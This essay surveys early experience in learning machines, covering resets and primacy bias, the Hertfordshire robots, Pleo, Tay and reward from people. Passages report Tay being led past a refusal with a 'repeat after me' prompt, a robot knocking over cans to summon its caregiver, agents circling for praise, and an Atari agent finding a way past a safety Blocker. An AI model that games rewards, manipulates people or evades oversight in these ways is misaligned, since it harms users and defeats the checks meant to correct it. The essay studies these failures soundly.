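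Achille and colleagues traced the effect to Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's output depends on its weights. It rose quickly early in training and then declined, and the network's sensitivity to blur followed a similar curve. After prolonged blur, the strongest connections were in the top layer. The network could reorganise and strengthen the middle layers only if it received clear pictures early enough.

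This is evidence of lost competence in image classifiers, which learned from a fixed set of pictures. A robot with poor early vision would also act on what it saw, so it would collect different experience from a robot that saw clearly. The experiment does not measure whether this difference would add to the damage.

### Agents that learn a model of the world

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the results of each action, and train their policy largely on its predictions. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, found that resetting such an agent's policy and critic can make it worse. When the task was to control a simulated one-legged hopper, resets greatly improved an ordinary SAC agent but worsened an agent trained with MBPO, an algorithm that uses a world model.

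The researchers then varied how often they updated each part of MBPO. MBPO normally updates its world model once every 250 steps, and performance fell significantly when they increased this rate fivefold or tenfold. By contrast, updating the policy and critic more often improved performance up to 40 updates per step, and performance declined only at 80.

Qiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the data each part receives. The world model learns from a limited amount of real experience, which it can easily overfit. The policy trains on a much larger supply of predictions, and the errors in those predictions add variety.

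They therefore reset the world model but not the policy. This improved performance on three of four simulated tasks when the model learned at ten times the usual rate. With another algorithm, DreamerV2, the interquartile mean over 20 tasks rose only from 762 to 783, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

A developer would therefore need to know which part of a robot has overfitted before resetting anything. Suppose the cup robot's first cups were all plastic beakers, and its world model learned that a hard grip never breaks a cup. Resetting the policy would erase the robot's other skills, and the new policy would learn the hard grip again from the unchanged world model.

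### Making resets less necessary, or less disruptive

Resets do not change the contents of the buffer or the way the algorithm draws from it. Kang and colleagues trained SAC agents at ten updates per step on two simulated tasks, one with a walking humanoid. They reset the agent seven times, but its critic's errors on recent experience still grew as training continued.

They added two measures. The first makes old experiences less likely to return. An experience that is $a$ steps old has the weight

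$$w(a)=\max\left(0.1,\;0.9999^{a}\right)$$

so its weight falls to one half after about 6,900 steps and stops falling at one tenth after about 23,000. The minimum keeps old experiences available, because in practice forgetting them almost completely can harm performance. The other measure adds new layers to the critic during training, which early data have not yet shaped. With both measures, final scores were 53 per cent higher than with resets alone on the humanoid task and 27 per cent higher on the other. Kang and colleagues call this a small-scale experiment. They tested their full method on 41 simulated tasks, with three runs of each.

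Lyle and colleagues temporarily raised the learning rate instead of discarding weights. In agents that play Atari games, performance dropped at first, as it does after a reset, but recovered faster. A high learning rate also made some agents unstable, and the researchers got better results by raising it repeatedly early in training and then keeping it low. Developers can also reinitialise only the parts of a network that contribute little to its output. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) lists this among several remedies in its discussion of robots that must keep adapting.

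How quickly the surroundings change also matters. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that much of this research exaggerates the loss of plasticity by switching abruptly between tasks. Its experiments show that networks can keep their plasticity when conditions change gradually, and that a developer can soften an abrupt change by blending the old task into the new one. This would be a form of shaping. For example, the cup robot's makers could begin in an empty kitchen and slowly increase the share of sessions with people present.

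*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of randomness in an agent's actions significantly affected how much plasticity it lost. The setting a developer chooses to make a robot try new actions may therefore also affect how well it learns from the results.

Real robots also have imperfect sensors, which most simulated experiments leave out. Bordne and Biedenkapp added random errors to what their agents observed. Resets helped on the two harder tasks of the three, and the overall advantage of resets grew as the errors increased. But resets did not prevent all the damage. In the most difficult settings, agents failed mainly because their critics' estimates became unstable, and on the humanoid task resets gave no advantage at the highest noise level.

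*Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) addresses the temporary collapse in performance after a reset by training several networks together and resetting them one at a time. The paper also tests agents that received a penalty for unsafe events as well as a reward for success. Ordinary resets led to prohibitively high penalties during training, which the group of networks avoided.

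Maheshwari and colleagues point out that a newly reset network in such a group can still influence what the agent does. In AltNet, two networks alternate between acting and learning from a shared buffer. At each changeover, AltNet resets the network that has been acting, and the one that has been learning takes over. Across four simulated bodies and two replay ratios, AltNet's average score over training was about 12 per cent higher than with ordinary resets and 6 per cent higher than with the method of Kim and colleagues. It also avoided the sudden drops.

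AltNet's performance on the quadruped task declined when the researchers stopped the resets after 400,000 steps. A robot that relied on this method would therefore need regular resets for as long as it kept learning.

### When the early experience is pre-training

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that are first trained on a large fixed dataset and then learn by reinforcement from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. It treats the first stage, called pre-training, as the model's early experience.

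They began with a smaller experiment in which they could control everything. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, making the frequency of the $i$-th most common digit proportional to $i^{-1.2}$, so the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then continued training it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for each correct answer.

The researchers measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance is

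$$1-(1-p)^{k}$$

Coverage can fall while average accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50 per cent of attempts and a second in 10 per cent. Given ten attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the first and has a 65 per cent chance of solving the second. If training raises the first success rate to 95 per cent and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy rises from 30 to 47.5 per cent, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

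In the digit experiment, coverage shrank when reinforcement learning started from the pre-trained network, but not when it started from random weights. Training mainly on the rare digits increased coverage at first, but coverage later fell because the network was forgetting the common ones. The more unequal the pre-training data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

The language models showed a related pattern. When trained on a mix of easy and hard problems, they improved mostly on the easy ones, and their internal representations changed little from pre-training. Hard problems did the most to extend what the models could solve, but prolonged training on them made the models forget how to solve easier ones.

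Nguyen and colleagues did not test robots, but if robot models behave in the same way, a cup robot could become very good at handling the mugs that filled its demonstration data and make little progress with an unusual two-handled cup, even after many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also use "primacy bias" more broadly than Nikishin and colleagues do, applying it to pre-training data, which may be plentiful and useful, unlike 100 steps of clumsy running. Resetting a whole pre-trained model would remove the bias, but also nearly everything that made the model useful.

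### Resetting a robot near people

In a simulator, a reset agent can fall over thousands of times without hurting anyone, but Maheshwari and colleagues warn that the drop after a reset "can be dangerous in real-world settings". Suppose the cup robot chooses a movement 20 times a second, and its makers reset it every 200,000 steps, as Nikishin and colleagues did with SAC. It would lose its skills every 2 hours and 47 minutes of movement. If it needed 3,000 steps to recover, it would spend two and a half minutes swinging its arm with little control. Recovery could take much longer on a harder task.

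Nikishin and colleagues suggest a period of training without action after each reset, so the makers could keep the robot parked while its new network learned from the buffer. They also suggest moving gradually from the old policy to the new one, but this would need care on a robot. If the old policy passes a person on the left and the new one passes on the right, averaging their movements could send the robot straight into the person.

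AltNet alternates between two networks, which would keep an untrained network from controlling the robot after a reset. But each new network takes over having learned only from the other network's experience, without ever having acted itself. Before a changeover, the robot's makers would want to test the new network in a simulator or an empty room. They would also want to keep the old network in case the new one failed, but AltNet as published resets the old network immediately.

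All these experiments measure how well agents perform their tasks, so they leave open whether a reset that restores an agent's ability to learn would improve its conduct, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

The buffer of the robot that learned to remove half-full mugs of tea contains a reward of 1 for every mug it took, so a new network trained on that buffer would learn to take the tea again, perhaps more efficiently. The reset could also erase good habits. If the robot had learned from its makers' demonstrations to stop when a child came near, and those demonstrations were not in the buffer, the new network could not learn from them. The makers would need to add the demonstrations to the buffer and correct the rewards for taking tea before they trained the new network.

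## Robots raised in rich, ordinary and deprived surroundings

The agents that overfitted their first experiences existed only in software. Few researchers have given physical robots the same program but different early surroundings, then compared how they developed. Lones, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) did this at the University of Hertfordshire with the Koala, a medium-sized wheeled robot, and reported it in *From Sensorimotor Experiences to Cognitive Development*. They let one robot develop in their laboratory, another in the same laboratory with more objects in it, and a third in a cardboard box.

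The robot raised in the box failed every later test. But the researchers raised only one robot in each environment, and they had built much of the link between stimulation and learning into the program.

### Needs, hormones and a network that grows

The Koala had 14 infrared distance sensors and a webcam with a microphone. Its program tracked three needs. Energy fell as the motors ran, health fell when the robot collided hard enough with something, and temperature rose with speed. The robot restored energy or health by standing close to the right kind of object, which the researchers called a resource. It could cool down only by moving less. A full charge lasted about five minutes.

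Instead of a reward, the Koala's program used artificial hormones, which were simply numbers that rose and faded. Each need had a hormone that rose as the need went unmet. Two more hormones stood for curiosity and stress, and in each cycle of 62.5 milliseconds the program released

$$\text{curiosity}=\frac{P+R}{S},\qquad \text{stress}=D\times T\times N$$

Here $P$ is stimulation that the robot has learned to associate with meeting a need, $R$ is any recovery of a need during that cycle, and $S$ is the current level of the stress hormone. $D$ is the sum of the unmet needs, $T$ is the total stimulation, and $N$ is stimulation associated with a need getting worse. Because the stress formula multiplies its terms, a well-supplied robot releases little stress hormone even in strange surroundings. Stress also suppresses curiosity.

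The robot's neural network started with three input nodes, one output node for each need and nothing in between. It added a node when the sensors produced an unfamiliar pattern, or when two or more of the added nodes fired together. Each connection had a strength $w$ between 0 and 1, which rose when the nodes at its ends fired together and fell when they did not. A strong connection therefore marked something that had behaved predictably. The curiosity and stress hormones multiplied the signal through each connection by

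$$m=w\,k_S\,S+(1-w)\,k_C\,C$$

where $C$ is the level of the curiosity hormone, and $k_S$ and $k_C$ are the robot's sensitivities to the two hormones.

Suppose both sensitivities are 1, and the robot is between a familiar wall ($w=0.9$) and an unfamiliar tin can ($w=0.2$). With curiosity at 1 and stress at 0.2, the factor is 0.84 for the can and 0.28 for the wall, so the can has more influence on where the robot goes. If the two levels are swapped, the factor is 0.92 for the wall and 0.36 for the can.

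The sensitivities also changed with the robot's history of exposure to each hormone. Lones and colleagues call this mechanism epigenetic, after the processes that change gene expression in animals. The mechanism gave the surroundings a second, slower way to alter the robot's behaviour.

### An hour of development

Each robot developed once, for 60 minutes. For the first ten minutes, a human caregiver brought it resources when it needed them. The caregiver treated all three robots identically. The network had no pre-training, so the robots had to learn during this time what a resource looked like. The caregiver then left, and each robot spent the remaining 50 minutes in its own environment.

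In the standard environment, an open laboratory, the robot at first headed for a resource whenever a need fell below about 90 per cent, and it often changed target halfway. Its hormone sensitivities then adjusted to the lower levels, and it began to wait until a need had fallen to about 60 per cent. It drove more slowly, overheated and collided less, and recovered from shortages 54 per cent faster. It spent 93 per cent of its time searching for resources in the first half-hour and 59 per cent in the next ten minutes. This fell to 21 per cent later, when it had begun to follow walls and use landmarks.

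This left the robot time to explore, but there was little in the laboratory to explore. Most objects were too heavy or too large to move, and the robot spent much of its last 20 minutes idle or pushing the small plastic balls that served as resources.

The rich environment, which Lones and colleagues call "novel", was the same laboratory with structures built from light tin cans and two small robots that wandered at random. For the first half hour, the Koala there developed almost exactly as the first one had. It then spent its free time following and pushing the small robots and bumping into the cans, some of which fell on it. Its stress hormone level rose, and it withdrew.

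In this program, an unpredictable result made an object count as more novel, so the Koala went back to the cans whenever its curiosity hormone was high and tried approaching them at different speeds and pushing them with different force. A learner subject to the hot-stove effect might never have gone near the cans again.

After 54 minutes the robot gently knocked over a structure, moved away and stopped. When the caregiver came in to rebuild it, the robot drove straight towards them. It repeated this sequence 11 times in the remaining six minutes. Lones and colleagues think the robot had probably learned that knocking over cans would bring the caregiver, whom its program rated as highly novel, and they treat this as a cognitive advance. But the surroundings that made the robot most competent also taught it a habit that people could easily find unacceptable. A family might object, for example,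 to a robot that tips over plant pots to make someone come.

In the box, the robot had resources directly in front of it and little room to move. It stayed mostly inactive for the whole 50 minutes, but Lones and colleagues do not describe it as stressed. This may be because their formula multiplies unmet needs, and a robot that can recharge without going anywhere has few of them.

Inactivity was also reasonable in the box, because the robot could keep itself supplied with almost no effort. *A Hormone-Driven Epigenetic Mechanism for Adaptation in Autonomous Robots* (2018), a later paper by the same three researchers, presents this kind of mechanism as a way for robots to exploit their current environment, and the robot in the box did that, at least in this sense. The habit became maladaptive only when the environment changed.

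### Four tests

After the hour, the researchers compared what the robots could do. They first set up two AIBOs, robot dogs made by Sony, as energy sources that charged the Koala four times as fast as the familiar source. They put a white AIBO directly in front of the Koala for ten seconds, then placed the AIBO and the familiar source about a metre away and recorded which one it approached. After ten rounds, they offered ten more choices with a black AIBO, without the ten-second demonstration.

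The next test was for object permanence, an infant's understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. The researchers hid a resource behind five tin cans as the Koala drove towards it from two metres away. In the last test, they measured how long the robot attended to a white ball, then altered its sensor readings so that the ball seemed to shrink as the robot approached. Psychologists run similar tests on infants, who tend to look longer at events that contradict their expectations.

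| Result | Rich | Standard | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the white AIBO | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Chose the black AIBO | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Found the hidden resource | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average attention to the shrinking ball | 50.0 s | 18.0 s | 18.6 s |
| Average attention to the normal ball | 16.5 s | 15.9 s | 18.7 s |

The robot from the box could still drive to the familiar energy source, and did so in all 20 choices, but it could not benefit from new evidence. It received ten demonstrations of a much better charger and never chose it. When the resource disappeared behind the cans, the robot stopped in eight of the ten trials.

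The cup robot avoided handles because of an early mishap with a wet one, but no such mishap had put this robot off the better charger. Lones and colleagues attribute the results to the size of the robots' networks. The robot from the rich environment had grown the most nodes and had more of them firing at once, which let it distinguish objects in more detail and recognise what the two AIBOs had in common.

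The test with the hidden resource also favoured that robot because it had spent part of its development pushing tin cans around, while the other two had never encountered one.

### Whether later experience could repair the deficit

Lones and colleagues wanted to know whether the differences were permanent or a temporary effect of the surroundings. The differences persisted after the move out of the box, at least until testing ended. Nobody then gave the deprived robot 50 minutes in the laboratory to see whether it caught up.

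The program gives reasons to expect either outcome. The network could add nodes at any age, so a deprived robot's network should have started to grow in richer surroundings. But strong connections changed slowly. The strength of a connection depended on a running count, capped at 10,000, which rose by one in each cycle when its two nodes fired together and fell by one when they did not. If two nodes fired together in every cycle, the count would reach the limit in just over ten minutes. If they then stopped firing together, it would take another ten minutes to return to zero. The ten demonstrations with the white AIBO lasted 100 seconds in total.

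The researchers also switched off the release of the curiosity hormone during the tests with the AIBOs, so that no robot would choose the new object just because it was new. But this removed the mechanism most likely to help a deprived robot recover.

The experiment also does not establish a critical period. To test for one, the researchers would have had to put a robot in the box after 50 minutes in the laboratory and see whether late deprivation did less harm than early deprivation.

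### One robot in each environment

For each test, the table reports ten trials of a single robot from each environment. These trials show how consistently each robot behaved, but not how a second robot from the same environment would have behaved. If the surroundings had made no difference, the three robots would still have finished in the expected order one time in six by chance.

The large gaps make chance a less likely explanation. The first half-hours in the standard and rich environments were also closely matched, which suggests that development was fairly repeatable. Still, testing several robots in each environment would have been far more convincing than running more trials with the same three.

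The box also deprived the robot of several things at once, leaving it with little to look at, no room to move and no need to search for supplies. Any one of these might have caused most of the deficit, and developers would need to know which. If the robot did badly because it never had to search, for example, they could reduce the harm by placing the charger across the room.

Some of the result follows from the design. A network that begins empty and adds nodes only when something stimulates it will stay small in a box. The designers also set stress to favour the familiar and curiosity to favour the unfamiliar. They did not program the wall-following or the trick with the cans, so those behaviours are better evidence of what experience alone can do.

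In an earlier version of the robot, the group trained the network in advance and then froze it. Most robots in 2026 are closer to that version than to the Koala in the box, so a dull first month would impair them much less.

Lones and colleagues compare their robots' progress with the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of infant development. The comparison can suggest experiments. It also makes the result feel familiar, because most people believe that neglect harms children. But that belief rests on evidence about children, and a robot with a different learning rule might be unchanged by a year of deprivation.

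### Caregivers who respond and caregivers who do not

The same laboratory had already studied how a caregiver's behaviour affects what a robot learns. It drew on attachment theory, John Bowlby's account of how infants use a caregiver as a secure base from which to explore. Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues (2012), in *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions*, put an AIBO robot on a child's play mat among colourful toys. Two neural networks learned patterns from its sensors, and the program calculated an "arousal" level that rose when the networks recalled a pattern inaccurately or had to change a lot to fit it.

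The robot's arousal level determined what it did next. At 0.2 or below, the robot turned to find something new. Between 0.2 and 0.6, it stayed still and kept learning what was in front of it. At 0.6 or above, it moved its head around to look for a human face. A person could lower the robot's arousal by stroking it or coming into view.

An experimenter played the caregiver in 20 runs of ten minutes each. In ten of them the experimenter answered every call for attention, and in the other ten stroked the robot a few times at the start and then left it alone. The average recall error was 0.35 with the attentive caregiver and 0.65 with the inattentive one. The average adjustment to the other network differed much less, at 0.60 and 0.64.

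The ignored robot did worse because it kept looking for a face, which left less time for the mat's features and brought other parts of the room into view that it also had to learn. Hiolle and colleagues state that the effect depends on networks that need repeated exposure to a pattern, and that a faster learning method would not have produced it. The effect depends just as much on the rule that high arousal makes the robot search for a person. The scores are also averages over the whole run, with no separate test at the end, so some of the gap may reflect where the camera was pointing.

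*Why should you care?* (Hiolle and Cañamero, 2008), an earlier comparison of styles of care, gives a reason to doubt that such effects last. According to the group's later summary, by the end of every run the robot had learned all the patterns it encountered, whether or not the caregiver responded, and was turning quickly round the arena in search of something new. In a small arena, an inattentive caregiver therefore changed the course of learning but did not prevent the robot from finishing. The group concluded that neither constant attention nor none at all was ideal.

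*Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* (2014) describes experiments in which a Nao humanoid robot stepped sideways along a table of coloured toys. The researchers gave the robot a "needy" profile, in which comfort wore off quickly and it often asked for help, and an "independent" profile, in which comfort lasted longer. An automated caregiver answered every request after one second. The researchers ran each profile ten times at a crowded table, and the results varied little between runs of the same profile. In a typical run, the independent robot covered the table twice in 140 seconds, while the needy one took 170 seconds. The researchers concluded that the independent robot explored more, while the needy robot learned more from each object.

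In the next experiment, the robot adjusted its own profile to the person looking after it. In five runs, an experimenter alternated between answering its calls and ignoring them. In a typical run, the robot became needier during about 150 seconds of prompt attention, then gradually became more independent again once the experimenter stopped responding. Its behaviour reflected how it had recently been treated, and good care at the start did not protect it from the effect of being ignored later.

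The designers chose the direction of that change. They programmed the robot to ask for less when ignored, although they note in their review of the psychology that insecurely attached children tend to cry more often and for longer. A designer who copied those children could have built a robot that becomes more demanding when neglected.

A robot's behaviour can also influence the care it receives. Hiolle and colleagues asked 21 adults at the Science Museum in London to spend three minutes with a needy AIBO and three with an independent one. Visitors enjoyed the needy robot more, rating it 3.85 out of 5 against 2.71, and said they were more willing to assist it, by 3.56 to 3.00, but they did not touch it significantly more. If people acted on this willingness over weeks at home, a robot that rarely asked for attention might get less teaching, but a six-minute museum trial cannot show whether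 they would.

### Pleo, the dinosaur with a childhood

While these experiments were under way, the California company Ugobe was selling a similar idea as a toy. Ugobe said that its robotic baby dinosaur, Pleo, formed a personality from its early experiences. In a joking preview before the planned launch in 2007, NOW Toronto warned that mistreatment would make the dinosaur bitter, with "no turning back".

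*Robot abuse* (Fernyhough, 2008) describes the best-known test, a film in which two BBC journalists played parents to a Pleo. The robot seemed contented under kind treatment, and under harsh treatment it ended up lethargic and, in Fernyhough's word, depressed. Fernyhough, a psychologist, found the behaviour convincing but called the experiment informal. The film gives only an impression of the robot's behaviour, which is weak evidence that early treatment had changed it and even weaker evidence that the change would last.

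Lethargy is especially hard to interpret in a Pleo. One owner reported on his website, Wayne's This and That, that when left alone, his Pleo would walk around for four or five minutes, then curl up and sleep for hours until somebody disturbed it. An observer who saw only the sleeping robot could easily mistake a programmed response to being left alone for the result of a bad upbringing.

Ten robots would have been a reasonable start. An experimenter could have treated five kindly and five harshly for a month, then treated all ten alike for another month. Throughout, observers who did not know the robots' histories could have counted how often each one approached a person. The first month's counts would have shown whether the treatment affected this behaviour, and the second month's whether the effect wore off.

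Popular Science's *The Smartest Robot Pet Yet* (2006) explained that Pleo owners would be able to install improved "personality coding" from a memory card or through a USB port. Replacing a Pleo's personality this way could repair the effects of bad treatment, but it might also remove whatever the robot had learned from a good owner.

In *aibo's personality*, a guide for owners, Sony makes the more modest claim that its robot dog's personality develops through experiences with its owner and may shift later if the owner's attitude changes or the dog gets a new toy. Owners could therefore change the effects of the first few weeks.

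## Learning from the people nearby: Tay and robots trained by reward

The caregivers in the Hertfordshire experiments were experimenters, and none of them wanted the robot to learn something bad. When a machine learns from the public, some people may want it to. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later. Tay was a language program with no body that handled only text and pictures, so its unacceptable behaviour can only suggest what might happen to a robot.

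### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft gave Tay the persona of a young American woman and, before releasing it, trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) explains that Tay used the technology of XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with 20 million registered users, mainly in China. Both programs could store earlier conversations, search them for exchanges like the present one and rank the possible replies. Microsoft told the public that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it.

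At first Tay produced harmless banter and lame jokes. A few hours after its release, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), someone posted a link to its account on the message board 4chan and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. The same day, Tay was praising Hitler and wishing death on feminists. By the time Microsoft suspended the account, Tay had posted more than 95,000 tweets, about 100 a minute.

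Much of Tay's worst material was repetition, which required no learning. Anyone who told Tay to "repeat after me" could dictate a tweet. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who first tried to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay in conversation. Tay replied that it didn't comment on such issues. The user then started the "repeat after me" game, and Tay complied.

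Tay also made remarks that users had not dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) also found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a cancer and claimed to love it.

IEEE Spectrum attributes the unprompted remarks to what the trolls had taught Tay. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had learned from them, which seems the safer reading. The remarks could have come from that day's users, from the data Microsoft had used before the release, or from a clumsy combination of the two. The contradictions about feminism look more like a program retrieving different people's remarks than one whose behaviour had shifted steadily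 in one direction.

Microsoft could have tested this by putting the same questions to Tay and to a copy frozen at release. Consistent differences between their answers would have shown what Tay picked up during the day. Outsiders could not make that comparison. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) criticises Microsoft for identifying the training material only as "public data".

### What Microsoft had not anticipated

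Microsoft first blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Two days after Tay's release, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised on the company's blog. He wrote that Microsoft had filtered Tay, tested it with varied groups of users and prepared for many types of abuse, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

Those protections included prepared replies on a few sensitive subjects, according to New America, among them the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Tay also refused the antisemitic prompt at first. This protection apparently didn't cover the part of the program that handled the request to repeat.

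MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) suggested that Microsoft should have blocked certain words and stopped Tay from repeating comments. This would have prevented most of the dictation, though a word list can't block an insult made from ordinary words. Microsoft went further with Tay's successor, Zo, which shut down conversations about politics and religion. A household robot can't similarly avoid every situation in which someone might teach it something bad.

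BuzzFeed News points out that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan without seeing anything like this. This suggests that the people who talked to Tay mattered a great deal. But the languages and platforms also differed, and New America notes that China restricts speech more tightly.

The attack came in Tay's first hours in public, so it was early experience in the simplest sense. But nobody showed that Tay was in a critical period. The same attack a year later might have worked just as well, particularly on subjects that no friendly user had raised.

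### A robot with "good" and "bad" buttons

Tay learned from what people said to it. A robot can also learn from people's judgments of its actions, which is closer to the punishments and rewards that Turing proposed. In August 2001, Boyd reported in *ROBOT* that the roboticist John Weng was teaching SAIL, a robot at Michigan State University, to obey spoken commands, travel down a hall and pick up toys. Its teachers could press a "good" or "bad" button after it acted, or say the word aloud.

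Techdirt's *Developmental Robots*, a short comment on the news, objected that the robot learns an act is bad only after doing it, and could cause some very bad results before its training is complete. The objection applies to any learner that judges an action only by what followed. A cup robot can learn not to drop a mug on someone's foot only after it has done so, and by then someone may be hurt.

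Technology Review's *Teachable Robots* shows Weng and a student, Xiao Huang, walking Weng's robot, SAIL, through the corridors and guiding it by pushing force sensors on the back of its shoulders. This partly solves the problem of late feedback, because a push can tell the robot what to do before it makes a mistake, whereas a trainer can use the button only afterwards.

### What people mean by praise

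A learning algorithm usually treats each reward as feedback on what the robot has just done, but people don't always intend it that way. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), in a study also called *Teachable Robots*, asked volunteers to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it rewards and punishments. The volunteers gave more rewards than punishments. Many also rewarded objects the robot had not yet touched, apparently to suggest what it should do next, but the algorithm applied these rewards to the robot's previous action. The robot learned more efficiently when Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate way to direct its attention.

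Generous praise also causes a problem that Knox and Stone (2012) named "positive circuits" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. If a robot can repeat a loop that brings more praise than punishment each time, it may get more reward by circling than by finishing the job. The effect depends on $\gamma$, the weight the robot gives to later rewards.

Suppose the family teaches the cup robot in stages. The robot earns +1 for carrying a cup from the table to the hall, and another +1 for taking it from the hall and loading it, which ends the job. If it carries the cup back to the table, somebody says a mild "no" and the robot records −0.5.

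When the robot is in the hall, finishing is worth 1. A round trip to the table and back is worth $-0.5+\gamma$, because the scolding comes first and the praise one step later. Each further round trip counts for $\gamma^2$ as much as the one before, so circling for ever is worth

$$(-0.5+\gamma)(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots)=\frac{\gamma-0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The last column of the table below shows the same loop when the family scolds as firmly as it praises, at −1.

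| $\gamma$ | Finishing | Circling, scolding of −0.5 | Circling, scolding of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 | −0.53 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 | −0.50 |

With mild scolding, circling becomes the better choice once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.82. The robot then carries one cup back and forth all evening, to repeated applause. The family would find this habit useless, but it maximises the robot's reward, so by that measure it isn't maladaptive.

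Firmer scolding removes the loop at every value of $\gamma$. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved a general version of this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A designer can give each situation a score $\Phi$ and add a reward of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ when the robot moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. This extra reward never changes which policy is best. If the table scores 0 and the hall scores 1, then with $\gamma=0.9$ the robot gains 0.9 on the way out and loses 1 on the way back. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and the round trip adds up to zero. But families don't praise by formula, so the robot's makers would have to convert their praise into rewards of this form.

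Lowering $\gamma$ also works. Knox and Stone found that learners needed to give little weight to future human reward in tasks that end at a goal. But a robot trained this way depends on people to reward each step, and it won't accept a small penalty now for a larger benefit later.

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), the same two researchers still had the robot learn from expected future reward, but changed the task so that it did not end at the goal. In the cup example, suppose the robot returns to the table after loading each cup and always finds another one there. The return takes one step and earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$, continuing to clear cups is worth 6.7 from the hall, compared with 2.1 for circling. This would work until the last cup of the evening, when circling would become attractive again.

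Each of these remedies still treats praise as something to accumulate. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had people train a virtual animal. The feedback better matched what trainers would give if they were communicating which actions were correct than if they expected the animal to maximise its total reward. If so, a robot should take the applause in the hall as the message "yes, this way". Hearing the message again would add very little, so the robot would have no reason to go back for it. The evidence comes from training virtual learners, but people would presumably bring the same habits to teaching a robot.

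### Blocking a dangerous action before it happens

None of this answers Techdirt's objection, since even perfectly interpreted feedback arrives after the act. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person check each action a learning agent proposed before the agent could take it. If the action was catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty as though it had taken the original action.

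Since nobody can watch an agent for ever, the researchers used the person's decisions to train a second network, the Blocker, which then took over:

1. A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down, and blocked catastrophic actions.
2. The researchers trained the Blocker to imitate those decisions, and set it to err on the side of blocking too much.
3. The agent carried on learning at full speed for 12 to 24 hours while the Blocker watched every action.

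The agents played three Atari games in which the researchers classed certain events as catastrophes. In *Pong*, for example, moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen counted as one. Unsupervised agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With blocking, the agents caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well.

For comparison, the researchers penalised other agents for the same acts without blocking those acts. In *Pong* the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain in a game. The penalised agents became more careful, but their rate of catastrophes never appeared to settle at zero.

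In *Pong*, the cause seems to have been catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old lessons as it trains on new experience. As with Walter's machine and the stool, an agent that successfully avoids a danger gets no new experience of it. Even a blocked agent that had mastered the game attempted a forbidden move about once every 80 episodes. Removing the randomness from its choices alone did not help. When the researchers stopped it from learning, the attempts fell to about one in 300 episodes, and when they also removed the randomness, the attempts stopped.

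*Road Runner* was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but dying at the right moment let the agent replay that level and collect more points. An early Blocker prevented this until the agent had played 16 million frames. The agent then began moving along the top edge of the screen to a corner, where it waited for the pursuing Coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger because its training examples looked different. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for unsupervised agents.

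For a robot, this failure is more worrying than the forgetting, because the agent had an incentive to die and kept trying variations until one got past the blocker. If the tea-snatching robot had a blocker that recognised people by their faces, the robot might end up taking mugs from people who had turned their backs. The blocker would have stopped many of the snatches without changing the reward for snatching.

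### How much watching it would take

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour as

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs to judge one action, $\rho$ is the number of actions observed for each catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In *Pong* these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which multiply to about 4.4 hours.

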